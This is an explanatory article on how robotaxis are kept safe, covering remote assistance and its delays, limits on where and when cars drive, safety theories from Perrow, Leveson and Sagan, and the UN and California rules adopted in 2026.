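Remote assistance gives a stopped car access to human judgement, but it is usually too slow to prevent a collision. Cruise's assistants connected within about five seconds of the San Francisco crash, and a car travelling at 25 mph would cover 56 metres in that time. The car also has to wait for the assistants, which the Cruise car did not do.

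Remote assistants can work only with what the car sends them. A narrow question, such as whether a bus has its signals on, can draw an assistant's attention away from a child standing beside the bus. The assistant may also answer the question wrongly, as happened in Austin. If a company's assistants answered 10,000 questions a day and got 99.9% right, they would still give ten wrong answers daily.

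A rule that keeps the car stopped at an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answers, could be extended to a few other dangers, such as trains and people, where waiting needlessly is much better than wrongly driving on. If the rule covered every danger the sensors report, the car would be stuck behind an empty bag whenever its software misclassified the bag as a rock.

Remote help can also be too slow when many cars need it at once. If a power cut left 600 cars needing help from Waymo's 70 or so assistants at the same time, and each request took two minutes, the last cars would wait about 17 minutes. Hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles during a blackout in San Francisco, according to School Bus Fleet. Koopman and Widen describe another mass stranding, attributed to an overloaded phone network near a concert, although the stranded cars were on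 a different street.

Outsiders can't judge how much the cars depend on this help. Seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their assistants intervene. He also found that communication delays varied widely between companies, and that each company decided for itself how long a delay was dangerous.

### Driving only where the car can cope

A company can keep its cars out of conditions they can't yet handle, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways. Suppose snow accounts for 2% of a fleet's miles but 30% of its serious mistakes. By not driving in snow, the company would lose 2% of its service and avoid 30% of the mistakes. It wouldn't need to know what each mistake was or why it happened, so operating limits can also prevent mistakes caused by faults that nobody has discovered.

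The car still has to recognise when it has reached the limit. If it failed to detect snow in a tenth of the snowy miles, the company would avoid only about 27% of the mistakes, and perhaps fewer if the undetected snow was the most dangerous. A map can reliably mark a freeway entrance, but not the edge of a rainstorm or a patch of black ice.

Human operators normally enforce such limits themselves, as when a pilot decides not to fly into a storm. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car must enforce its limits itself, by refusing trips outside them and responding safely when conditions change during a trip. A car that starts downhill on a dry road and then meets ice is outside its limits and may be unable to stop.

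Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into many small parts, each with its own speed and following distance. The car would switch between them based on signs of what it might encounter. When it approached a bridge in near-freezing weather, it would drive as if the bridge were icy. If a ball rolled into the street, it would slow right down, because a child might follow. The car would use cautious default settings in any situation outside the defined parts.

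A company could start by limiting its cars to less than 20 kilometres an hour (12 mph) in most conditions and allow higher speeds only where it had shown them to be safe, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The service would be slow and would annoy other drivers. The researchers also had not yet worked out the mathematics for switching between parts.

Limits can also apply for a few hours a day. After Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, Koopman suggested the company could have put safety drivers in its cars, or avoided the buses by using the apps that track them. He also proposed a points system, like the one for human drivers, that would take robotaxis off the road or bar them from driving in certain conditions after repeated violations.

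If a self-driving service excludes a trip, the passenger may travel with a human driver instead. Exclusion therefore makes most sense where the car drives much worse than usual, such as in a flood, or where a single failure could kill a child.

### When every part works as designed

Several of these defences can fail together without any part breaking. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and where one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He also warned that adding safety devices can make such systems more dangerous, because they create new interactions.

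Robotaxis have both properties to some degree. In a blackout, one car can reasonably stop and signal for help when its software is uncertain how to proceed, but hundreds of cars doing so at once can block fire engines. The Cruise car stopped but set off again before a person could intervene.

A shared cause can also defeat several defences at once. If three defences each fail independently in one in 100 emergencies, all three fail together in one in a million. But suppose 5% of the first defence's failures happen because the software hasn't detected a person, and the other two defences use the same faulty description of the scene. All three then fail together in about one in 2,000 emergencies. The separate detection system in *AutoAgent0* is therefore a sensible idea, although separate systems can still share weaknesses.

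Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, agrees with Perrow that reliable parts can make an unsafe system, but is more hopeful about preventing accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. She argues that engineers should decide what the whole system must never do, then examine every command that could make it do so. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it or continue it for too long.

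The command to pull over, for example, is dangerous if a person is under the car, or if the car carries it out before anyone has checked the surroundings. Withholding the command is dangerous if the car is on a rail crossing. Examining each command in this way suits unrecorded situations well, because a car has a limited number of commands but can meet an almost unlimited number of scenes. The method still depends on engineers imagining the circumstances that make a command dangerous.

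The main reply to Perrow came from researchers who studied organisations with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control centres and US Navy aircraft carriers. They credited constant training, backup checks, open reporting of small mistakes and allowing junior staff to halt an operation. Airlines have also become extremely safe, although aircraft are complex and problems can develop quickly. Scott Sagan countered in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of close calls with US nuclear weapons, that a good safety record can be largely due to luck.

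Airline safety is good evidence that such accidents can become very rare, but airliners fly in controlled airspace with trained crews, while robotaxis share the street with children, cyclists and drunk drivers. Airlines and investigators also share a lot of information about close calls, whereas Tesla withholds the written descriptions of its crashes. Robotaxi companies could adopt the airlines' open reporting.

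### What do regulators require?

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require most of these defences in some form. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must submit a safety case and show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The system must also carry out a safe fallback when needed. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that manufacturers must have their safety management audited, monitor their cars after release and fit them with equipment that records safety data.

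The rules are less specific about how well each defence has to work. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the drafts relied more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This makes sense for situations that nobody can list in advance, because a company could tune its cars to pass a fixed set of tests. But it also means regulators have to find the gaps in a safety case that the company wrote, which is hard. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the rules the beginning of a framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

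The rules are binding in places that approve vehicles before sale, including the European Union, Japan and South Korea. The United States, China and Canada supported the rules, but each has to decide whether to put them into its own law.

Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that California requires companies to give emergency crews a two-way link with a 30-second response time, and to direct their cars to leave an area within two minutes of an emergency order. The state has also set standards for remote assistants, and its DMV can restrict where or when a company drives. NHTSA, the federal regulator, plans to ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving, and expects to choose driving skills that it can check with objective, repeatable tests.
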